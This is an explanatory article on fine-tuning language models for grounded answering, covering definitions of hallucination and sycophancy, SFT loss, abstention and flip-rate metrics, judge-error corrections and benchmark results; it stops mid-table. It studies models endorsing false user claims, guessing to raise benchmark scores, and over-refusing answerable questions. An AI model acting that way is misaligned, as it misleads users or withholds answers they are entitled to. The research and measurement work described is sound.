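# Fine-tuning language models on grounded answering to reduce invented facts and agreement with false user claims

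## The two failures and the training meant to reduce them

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on requests and good responses. The resulting instruction-tuned model will answer almost any question in the same fluent prose, whether or not it has a basis for the answer. It sometimes makes unsupported claims, which researchers call hallucination, and sometimes confirms a user's mistaken claim, which they call sycophancy.

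Developers can train against both failures with example answers in which the assistant keeps to a text supplied with the question, called a passage, corrects the question if it rests on a mistake, and declines to answer if the information is missing. Answering only with what the passages support is called grounded answering. A person can paste in a passage, or a search system can find it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages and gives them to the model along with the question. What the model can recall without a passage is called its parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights.

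### Hallucination

A model might be given a passage about a fictional bridge that reads, "The Harlow Bridge opened on schedule in 1932. A second deck was added in 1957." If a user asks when the bridge opened and the model answers 1935, it has hallucinated by any definition. Other cases are less clear, because "hallucination" can mean either that a claim contradicts the facts or that it lacks support in the passages.

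Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, build their taxonomy on roughly this split. Their example of a "factuality hallucination" is a response crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Among their "faithfulness hallucinations" is a summary that puts the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the retrieved text has the Great Lakes region. (Their faithfulness category is wider than lack of support. It also takes in ignored instructions and arithmetic that contradicts itself.)

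The source-based sense of "hallucination" is the older one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and then to summarization, where it meant a phrase with no basis in the document, even a true one. The word later came to be used for fluent falsehoods in general.

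Truth and support from the passage are separate tests. If the Harlow Bridge also carried trams but the passage doesn't mention them, a model that adds this fact is right but has no support for it. If a misprint in the passage gives the year as 1923, a model that repeats the date is wrong even though the passage supports it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark that reply as a hallucination, but someone grading general knowledge would not.

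Supported falsehoods occur in practice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, ClashEval, in which models adopted incorrect retrieved content over their own correct answer in more than 60% of cases, though less often the more implausible the error was. Grounded answering does not prevent this, because a model that repeats the retrieved error is doing what it was trained to do.

Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what it treats as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is then judged true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This is useful because, as they point out, "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless readers know what the evaluators treated as the truth. But the rule is too lenient for grounded answering. If the passage is the only authority,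 an invented construction cost for the bridge counts as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination, even though this kind of training is meant to prevent such inventions. The stricter test, which counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination, fits better.

The published labels are best avoided because two that look like synonyms have nearly opposite meanings. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, *factuality hallucination* means content that conflicts with real-world facts. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms, repeats a definition of "factual hallucination" as correct content that a reader could not infer from the source.

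### Sycophancy

For factual questions, a usable definition of sycophancy is endorsing a user's false claim that the model would reject if asked neutrally. A model that agrees that a bridge opened in 1928 may simply not know when it opened. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) limits its data set of sycophantic replies to facts that a model judges correctly. The data set also pairs false claims with true ones and attaches the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right." Agreement is therefore not a fault in itself, and the reply counts as sycophantic only when the claim is false.

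*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more loosely, as a model's tendency to change a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. Read literally, this definition includes a model that changes a wrong answer to a right one because the user corrected it.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives some cue to a belief, the response shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Politeness does not qualify, and neither does changing an answer after the user provides better evidence. The definition includes a less obvious form that they call premise endorsement. If a user asks why the Harlow Bridge opened late when it did not, a model that explains the delay has accepted a false premise without explicitly agreeing with it. The definition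 also covers much more than factual error, including unearned praise. So far it rests on a position paper and a 48-item annotation pilot, which is thin support for such a broad definition.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that the term "sycophancy" has even been applied to retrieval systems that return documents matching the slant of the query. It also notes that one pair of researchers replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two versions of a 2024 preprint.

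The two failures overlap. If a model would answer 1932 to a plain question but replies "Yes, 1928" to a user who suggests 1928, the reply is sycophantic, factually wrong and unsupported by the passage. But a model can also invent a cost without any pressure from the user.

### Three uses of "confirmation bias"

In psychology, confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports a view one already holds. Language model researchers use the term for at least three different behaviours, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

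Going along with the framing of a prompt is closely related to sycophancy. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, compare asking whether science has shown the flavour enhancer MSG to be harmful in small doses with asking which specific health risks science has proven. The second, leading version tends to produce a list of alleged harms. Such rewordings strongly affected accuracy across the models they tested. They accept that following the slant is fine when the user wants one side of a question, but see it as a problem when the user wants to know what is true.

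Models can also favour passages that match what they already have in their weights. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked each model a question without any passage and had it write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers discarded cases where a passage did not support its answer, or where the model wavered even when shown its own background text. Given only the contrary passage, models mostly adopted its answer. Given both passages, they tended to stay with the one that matched their memory. These were models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, so the finding describes older systems more than current ones. Kim and Torr's models rely too heavily on the prompt, whereas these discount part of it, and training on conflicting passages targets this second behaviour.

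In *Synthetic Paths to Integral Truth*, Lee and Oh (2025) widen this use to cover any answer built from only some of the relevant passages. In their example, the model has material on two of Tom Brady's Super Bowls but names his opponent in only one. This is a defect, but nothing in the example shows that a prior belief caused it, and "incomplete answer" would describe it equally well.

The last use is choosing tests. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Peter Wason's 1960 experiment for language models. In the original, people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the hidden rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" and tries only triples like 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 is told yes each time, and may never find out that any increasing numbers fit the rule. Over up to 45 rounds, the models also mostly proposed triples that fitted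 their current guess. Prompts that encouraged them to try counterexamples raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%.

The "eleven" models are eight models in eleven settings, since three of them ran both with and without written-out reasoning. The headline figures of 42% and 56% match the average of the six settings with reasoning. In the other five, the paper's own figures average 19% at the start, 25% with a prompt to think in opposites, and 13% with a prompt to track two complementary rules. Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess is not always a bias, because such a test can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this objection but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. No user asserts anything in this game and there is no passage to answer from, so progress at it is little evidence of progress on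 hallucination or sycophancy.

These uses can be hard to separate in experiments. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave the model a wrong hypothesis before it began to search, and accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that when the hypothesis came from the user, the drop could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. *DERELAB* (2026) uses the term for another behaviour, keeping an earlier conclusion after new evidence undermines it, and finds it in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task.

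### Supervised fine-tuning

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained the habit into the models using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. They recorded a model's moves under the counterexample prompt, then trained the model to make the same moves without that prompt. Its discovery rate rose to about what it had been with the prompt.

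A single training example works as follows. The developer writes a prompt, say the bridge passage and the question of when the bridge opened, and a target answer, "In 1932." Software joins the two into one sequence, with markers that separate the user's part from the assistant's, and cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the target answer the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

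L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer. Say the target has three tokens, "In", "1932" and the full stop, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11, or about 1.02. The training algorithm nudges the weights so that these probabilities go up. If the probability of "1932" rises to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.43.

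The sum covers only the target answer. The model's predictions depend on the prompt, but failing to predict the prompt's own words adds nothing to the loss. Practitioners call this masking the prompt tokens. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is otherwise the same as in pretraining, the initial stage in which the model learns to continue vast amounts of ordinary text. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere, describes the same method in a commercial model.

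The convention of masking may not be the best choice. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and answer tokens. The standard setting was not the best on average in any of their 15 pairings of model and data set, and the best setting beat it by about 6.5% in relative terms. But they chose the best of 35 settings by its score on the same benchmarks, which inflates the gain, and none of those benchmarks measures grounded answering.

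The formula has no term for truth or for support. If a target answer includes a cost that is nowhere in the passage, SFT raises the probability of stating that cost just as it would for a correct date, so the model can learn about grounding only from the choice of examples. The usual version, which Chatterjee and colleagues write out, divides the total by the number of answer tokens in the whole data set. Every token then counts equally, so a 200-token explanation has twenty times the weight of a ten-token refusal.

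SFT normally comes after pretraining and is followed by preference training and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Ok and colleagues used DPO with better answers that drew on all the relevant passages and worse ones that drew on a single passage or distorted it. Unlike SFT, this gives the model explicit examples of what to avoid. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers and a program checks them, mostly in areas like mathematics and code. Lambert describes more elaborate recipes from 2026, in which developers train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one, but general SFT still comes first.

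### Five prompts about one bridge

This passage about the Harlow Bridge can illustrate every kind of example answer the training needs: "The Harlow Bridge opened on schedule in 1932. A second deck was added in 1957."

| Prompt | Type | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | Answerable | It opened in 1932. |
| What did it cost? | Unanswerable | The passage has no information about the cost. |
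| Why did it open late? | False premise | It didn't open late. It opened on schedule in 1932. |
| When was it completed? | Ambiguous | That depends on what you mean. The bridge opened in 1932, and a second deck followed in 1957. |
| It opened in 1928, didn't it? | False user claim | No, it opened in 1932. |

The reply about the cost is an abstention, which means that the model declines to answer and says that the information is missing. Giving the same reply to the question about the opening date would be over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly. Over-refusal is the obvious risk of this sort of training.

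The question about lateness and the claim about 1928 both contain an error, but the user treats the first as background and presents the second for approval. A model could learn to catch one and still miss the other. The ambiguous question is the most awkward of the five. The passage dates an opening and an addition, and opening is not quite the same as completion, so the target gives both events and leaves the choice to the user. Because "1932" and "1957" would each be a defensible guess, neither alone makes a good target.

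All five targets depend on the passage being present. Without it, the model has nothing to answer from, since it can have no parametric knowledge of an invented bridge. It should say each time that it doesn't know, including when the user proposes 1928. If the bridge were real and famous, giving that answer about its opening date would be over-refusal.

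## How invented answers, refusals and agreement with false claims are measured

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After training on examples of abstention, it gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. There are several ways to calculate its error rate. In the table, c, w and a are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and n is the total.

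| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per question | c/n | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers per question | w/n | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | w/(c + w) | 40% | 16.7% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | w/(w + a) | 100% | 20% |
| Correct minus wrong answers, per question | (c − w)/n | 20% | 40% |

If hallucination means an answer that the facts contradict, then it is accurate to say that this model's hallucinations fell by 75%, 58% or 80%. None of these percentages shows that the model also lost at least 10 correct answers. It may have lost more, because it could also have learned to answer a few questions that it used to get wrong. Readers need all three counts to see both the drop in hallucinations and the loss of correct answers.

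Published figures differ in this way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 closed-book questions, which the model answers without passages or a search tool. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, as in the fourth row of the table, except that the test also has a category for partly correct answers. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, wrongly explains the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It credits Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model failed to get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

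A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. On these figures, Haiku scores higher, at about −6 compared with about −10 for GPT-5.

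### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring helps hallucination persist through post-training. If a model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model tuned for high scores should never abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, but it may still score an abstention lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

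They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated openly in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost one point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost nine. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) The Omniscience Index corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. A model that abstains from everything gets zero on any scale of this kind, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation: at launch, zero would have ranked fourth among 36 models.

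Kalai and colleagues also give a statistical reason why models have so much to guess about. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. The researchers prove a lower bound on errors that depends on the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fit ordinary text poorly, and pretraining optimizes models to fit that text well.

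The arithmetic behind the argument about grading is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different grading rules, so it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from developers chasing benchmark scores. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with mathematics problems in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention earned c and an error earned 0, which is equivalent to the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold set at c and the points rescaled. They trained a model at five values of c, with a prompt instruction for each level of caution. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the error rate was 79.1% with no credit for abstaining and 8.9% at c = 0.8, while the success rate dropped by only 3.1 percentage points. At c = 0.8, the model must therefore have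 declined to answer at least 73% of the problems.

Credit for abstaining can change behaviour a great deal, but it did not do so reliably. On a maze task, standard reinforcement learning with c at 0.3 or above led the model to always take the safe option, and Arora and colleagues had to change the training objective to prevent this.

### Scoring abstention when there are passages

When questions come with passages, an evaluator can decide in advance which ones the model should decline to answer. For example, if the passages answer 50 of 100 questions, a model might correctly decline 40 of the 50 unanswerable questions but wrongly decline 20 of the 50 answerable ones.

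Suppose a model is given 50 unanswerable questions, answers 10 and declines 40, and also declines 20 answerable ones. Its **unsupported-answer rate** is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, 10 out of 50, or 20%. **Abstention recall** is the share that it declines, 40 out of 50, or 80%, so the two add up to 100%. **Abstention precision** is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, 40 out of 60, or 67%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.73.

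An F1 score for abstention is hard to interpret without the score of a model that always abstains on the same questions. If half of 100 questions are unanswerable, a model that declines all of them has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The score also depends on the mix of questions. If 70% were unanswerable, the same model would get 0.82.

Some of the 20 needless abstentions may not be over-refusals in the sense of withholding a correct answer, because the model might have got the question wrong if the passage was hard to read. To find out, the evaluator has to make the model answer.

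*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention with more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Some of the unanswerable ones are ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The paper concentrates on recall because precision was generally high. It also counts caveats, partial answers and remarks about what is wrong with the question as abstentions, so the model replies about the Harlow Bridge's missing cost, its imaginary delay and its ambiguous completion date would all qualify. High recall therefore shows that a model avoided a flat answer, but not that it properly corrected a false premise.

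Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, combine abstention with the quality of the answers themselves. Their TRUST-SCORE is the average of three F1 scores:

TRUST-SCORE = (F1 for grounded refusals + F1 for answer correctness + F1 for citations)/3

The refusal component is itself an average of two F1 scores, one for declining unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones. Averaging lowers the score of a model that refuses every question. On a balanced set, such a model gets 2/3 on refusals but zero on answering, for an average of 1/3.

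Song and colleagues measure answer correctness against a list of reference claims that a full answer should contain. Earlier evaluations counted how many of these claims appeared in the model's answer, whether they came from the passages or from the model's memory. If the passages supported only two of four reference claims, a model that kept to the passages could score at most 50%, while a model that filled in the rest from memory could score 100%. TRUST-SCORE counts only the claims that the passages support, so an answer containing both supported claims gets full marks. Averaging the scores over the questions the model answered gives precision, and averaging them over the answerable questions gives recall.

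The citation component measures whether the cited passages support each statement and whether each citation is relevant. Song and colleagues also report the answered ratio, the share of questions the model answers at all, but don't include it in the score.

A question counts as answerable if the passages support even one reference claim. This rule is generous, so a model loses marks if it declines because the passages support only a quarter of the answer. Because TRUST-SCORE is an average, it can also hide losses on one component behind gains on another. In the TRUST-SCORE paper's own training experiment, models beat competing methods on the overall score in 26 of 27 comparisons, but answer correctness rose notably for only two of nine models on one of the test sets.

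### Whether a model declines the right questions

In the opening example, the model declined 40 questions and its errors per attempt fell from 40% to 16.7%. Declining 40 questions at random would, on average, have left 36 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, so errors per attempt would have stayed at 40%. If the model had declined exactly the 40 questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly, it would have kept all 60 correct answers and made no errors.

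A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of a model's answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions it answers. The example gives two points, 40% risk at 100% coverage and 16.7% risk at 60% coverage, and varying how readily the model refuses gives more. A reader can then compare two models at the same coverage, which is fairer than comparing a model that often refuses with one that rarely does.

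Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, try to reduce the curve to one number. Their Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of declining each question and its probability of answering it wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

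Neither probability can be observed in a single run, so the correlation is estimated from two. The model may decline questions in the first run, and must answer the ones it declined in the second. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model first declined it and whether its eventual answer was right. The method assumes that two hidden quantities, a tendency to decline and a tendency to err, follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation ρ is the value that best fits the four counts, and the Refusal Index is (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

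Suppose the model from the opening example is forced to answer the 40 questions it declined, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. The four groups are then 50 answered and right, 10 answered and wrong, 10 declined but right when forced (the over-refusals), and 30 declined and wrong when forced. The best-fitting ρ is about 0.80, and the Refusal Index is about 0.78.

The index stays fairly steady when a prompt only makes a model more cautious. Across four such prompts and five models, it varied by 9% of its average, compared with 19% for correct answers per attempt and 31% for accuracy. It also agreed closely with a far more compute-heavy method that samples each question 100 times. However, it ranked models much less consistently across different tests than plain accuracy did, scoring 0.47 against 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and chance gives 0.25. After Pan and colleagues statistically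 removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index's rankings were more consistent than those of the alternatives.

The index reflects only the order in which a model declines questions, so it can't show whether the model declines too often and belongs alongside the three counts. The most relevant result for grounded answering is that the index fell from an average of 0.48 on closed-book questions about Wikipedia facts to 0.32 on a mixed set that included passages without the answer, and 0.24 on another that included conflicting passages.

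### Checking claims against passages

A program can check a short answer by matching its text against a reference answer. Checking a long answer based on passages requires interpreting the text. The usual method is to split the answer into sentences or claims and have an automatic judge check whether the passage supports each one. For example, if a model writes that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932 and cost £2 million, but the passage supports only the date, the judge should accept the date and reject the cost. Under a strict rule, one rejected claim makes the whole answer count as ungrounded.

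The judge can be a small model trained to recognise entailment (whether one text follows from another), which is how Song and colleagues check citations, or a general language model with grading instructions. With either judge, checking only for support would favour empty answers, because an answer like "the passage is about a bridge" is fully grounded. The original FACTS Grounding benchmark from Google DeepMind therefore had two stages. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that three models from different companies assessed whether each response was eligible, meaning that it dealt adequately with the request, and then whether it was grounded in the document.

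When no reference answer is available, a model's answer can be compared with those of other models. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*, giving more weight to models that disagree with deliberately wrong answers to the same question. The method costs under 30 cents per thousand answers, but it may miss a misconception that all the models share.

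Judges make mistakes too, and a reported rate includes them. Let p be the true share of answers that contain a hallucination, which here means a claim that the passages do not support. The judge's sensitivity is the share of those answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes. The share it flags in total is

observed = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

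and rearranging gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge detects hallucinations with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed hallucination rate of 10% means a true rate of (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 contain a hallucination, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 clean answers, so nearly half of the answers it flags are false positives.

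This affects the measured improvement as well as the starting rate. If training lowers the observed rate by half, from 20% to 10%, the true rate falls by two-thirds, from 17.6% to 5.9%. False alarms on clean answers do not decrease as the model improves, so they hide part of the progress.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures needed for such a correction, though for questions about images. Compared with human annotators, its judge caught 78.3% of contradictions and passed 82.3% of responses that had none. The judge would therefore mark 17.7% of responses as contradictions even for a model that never made any. The correction lowers the contradiction rate of GPT-5 mini, the best model on this measure, from 34.9% to about 28%. It raises Grok 4 Fast's rate from 78% to more than 99%, which is hard to believe. Either the estimates of judge error are imprecise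 or they do not hold equally for every model.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on answers from before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change this. A model trained on grounded answers will probably write shorter sentences, cite more and hedge differently, which may make its answers easier or harder for the judge to assess. Evaluators should compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on both sets of answers.

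Correcting a measured abstention rate for the judge's errors requires separate accuracy figures for abstentions and answers. Kirichenko and colleagues report that their judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels on abstention 88% of the time. If it were 88% accurate on both abstentions and answers, a model that abstained on 90% of unanswerable questions would appear to abstain on about 80%.

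### Measuring agreement with false claims

Testing for sycophancy requires asking a model the same question at least twice, once on its own as a neutral baseline and once with a false claim from the user. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up when the claim is added. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 neutral questions correctly. When the user suggests a wrong answer to each of those 60, the model keeps its correct answer on 45, repeats the user's error on 12 and says it doesn't know on 3. Its flip rate is 25% (15 out of 60), but the rate at which it endorses the false claim is 20% (12 out of 60).

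*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* breaks this down further by whether the model was right at first and whether the user was right. The averages below come from putting about 42,600 factual questions to 14 open-weight models.

| First answer | User's claim | Later answer counted | Name of rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | False | Wrong | Sycophancy | 19.5% |
| Correct | True | Wrong | Regression | 4.5% |
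| Wrong | True | Correct | Correction | 52.8% |
| Wrong | False | Correct | Self-correction | 9.6% |

The averages weight nine topics equally, although one has 52 questions and another more than 20,000, so the exact values mean little, but the contrast between them is still informative. Models dropped 4.5% of their correct answers even when the user agreed with them, so some flips under a false claim must be due to instability. A model that ignored what users said would have an excellent sycophancy rate but a poor correction rate, which measures a kind of responsiveness that most users would want to keep.

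The study's scoring also exaggerates sycophancy in places. It marks answers by matching text, so "I don't know" counts as a flip to a wrong answer. Some of the supposedly false claims also weren't false. For example, one of the most vulnerable questions was what sort of creature a water moccasin is. The expected answer and the user's suggestion can be labels at different levels, such as "snake" and "reptile", so a model that accepts "reptile" has become less specific but is still correct.

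The neutral baseline is also meant to limit the test to facts the model knows. One correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows a fact, because it may have guessed or been unsure. On geography questions, models abandoned 43% of their correct answers to the hardest questions, which none of three reference models could answer, and 11% to the easiest. A stricter filter would be to ask each question several times in different words and keep only those the model always gets right.

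Training can also distort the comparison. A model trained to abstain when its confidence is low will give fewer correct baseline answers, and those that remain will tend to involve the facts it recalls most reliably. Its flip rate could then fall even if it is just as likely as before to change its answer to any given question when a user disagrees. To avoid this, an evaluator can compare the model before and after training only on questions that both versions answered correctly at baseline, and report how many questions that leaves.

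The timing of the pressure also matters. In a first-prompt test, the false claim comes with the question, and the neutral answer comes from a separate conversation. In a follow-up test, the model answers first and the user then objects, so the model's earlier answer is in its context. In some follow-up tests, the user only asks "Are you sure?", and Laban and colleagues (2024) found that this could make models reverse correct answers. Such a reversal shows a lack of firmness rather than agreement with a false claim, because the user hasn't made one. The claim-framing study used only first-prompt pressure, so its rates do not apply to arguments that last several turns.

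The wording of the claim can also change the result considerably. Of the 21 wordings the study tried, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" reduced accuracy the most, by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Attributing the claim to an expert in the area had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. But the study acknowledges that "what do we think" could be read as a request to repeat what the user has just said, so part of the 29-point drop may come from the model following that request.

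The hesitant wording "I am not very sure that the answer is X" had the least influence. Whether the user claimed expertise hardly mattered, and neither did added pressure such as "Do not let me down with a wrong answer". Accuracy varied by at most 2 points within each of these two groups of wordings. Earlier studies had found that authority and social pressure strongly triggered agreement, often on questions open to dispute. A flip rate measured with one wording is therefore weak evidence of the rate with another, and a model trained only on examples that use "I think the answer is X" ought to be tested on claims phrased differently.

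### Results for frontier models

Cheng and colleagues published FACTS results in December 2025 that include a grounding test, in which models write long answers from a document, and a closed-book test of facts found in Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all close to 70%. Gemini 3 Pro led the closed-book test with 76.4%.

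A model's scores for recall and grounding can differ widely. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory but only 36.2% on grounding, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% from memory and 69.9% on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall but 5 points lower on grounding. The grounding scores come from an updated version of the test with new judges, so they are not comparable with the 83.6% that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored on the original. All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

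Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025 with results for 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. This is a good reason to test abstention after reasoning training, but the results don't show how current models behave.

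More recent figures exist for AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, keeps adding models.

| Date | Highest index | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| Around the start of October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

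When the index launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis's April figures, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy but came third on the index, with 20 points. Small gaps between the top scores may not be reliable, since Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46 between the September and October figures, a bigger change than Jackson and colleagues found when they repeated the same test.

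For two Anthropic models, the steep rise in the index comes from knowing more, not from holding back when they don't know. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of questions right, and its index of 4.8 implies that it got about 31% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and, with an index of 46, about 22% wrong. It makes fewer errors overall, but among the questions it fails to get right, it gives a wrong answer about 69% of the time, up from 49% for the older model. This doesn't prove that the newer model is more reckless, because the questions it fails to get right are presumably harder. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's September figures, 1%, because it almost never attempted an answer.

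## How ordinary instruction tuning leads models to invent facts and neglect supplied text

Human annotators or other language models write most of the target answers for instruction tuning, often without checking what the model being trained already knows. Suppose one answer gives the birthplace of an obscure engraver, and the base model (the model after pretraining) cannot recall it. Fine-tuning on this answer trains the model to state the birthplace anyway. The model may memorise that fact, or it may learn more generally to supply plausible details.

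If a prompt includes a passage but the model can produce the target answer from memory, it can lower the loss without using the passage. Training may then strengthen the model's recall and weaken its use of supplied text.

### Facts that the base model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first problem with closed-book questions, so hallucination here means a factually wrong answer. To find out what their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew, they first asked it each question under ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

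| Category | The correct answer appears | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | As the most likely answer under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | As the most likely answer under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only among the sampled answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
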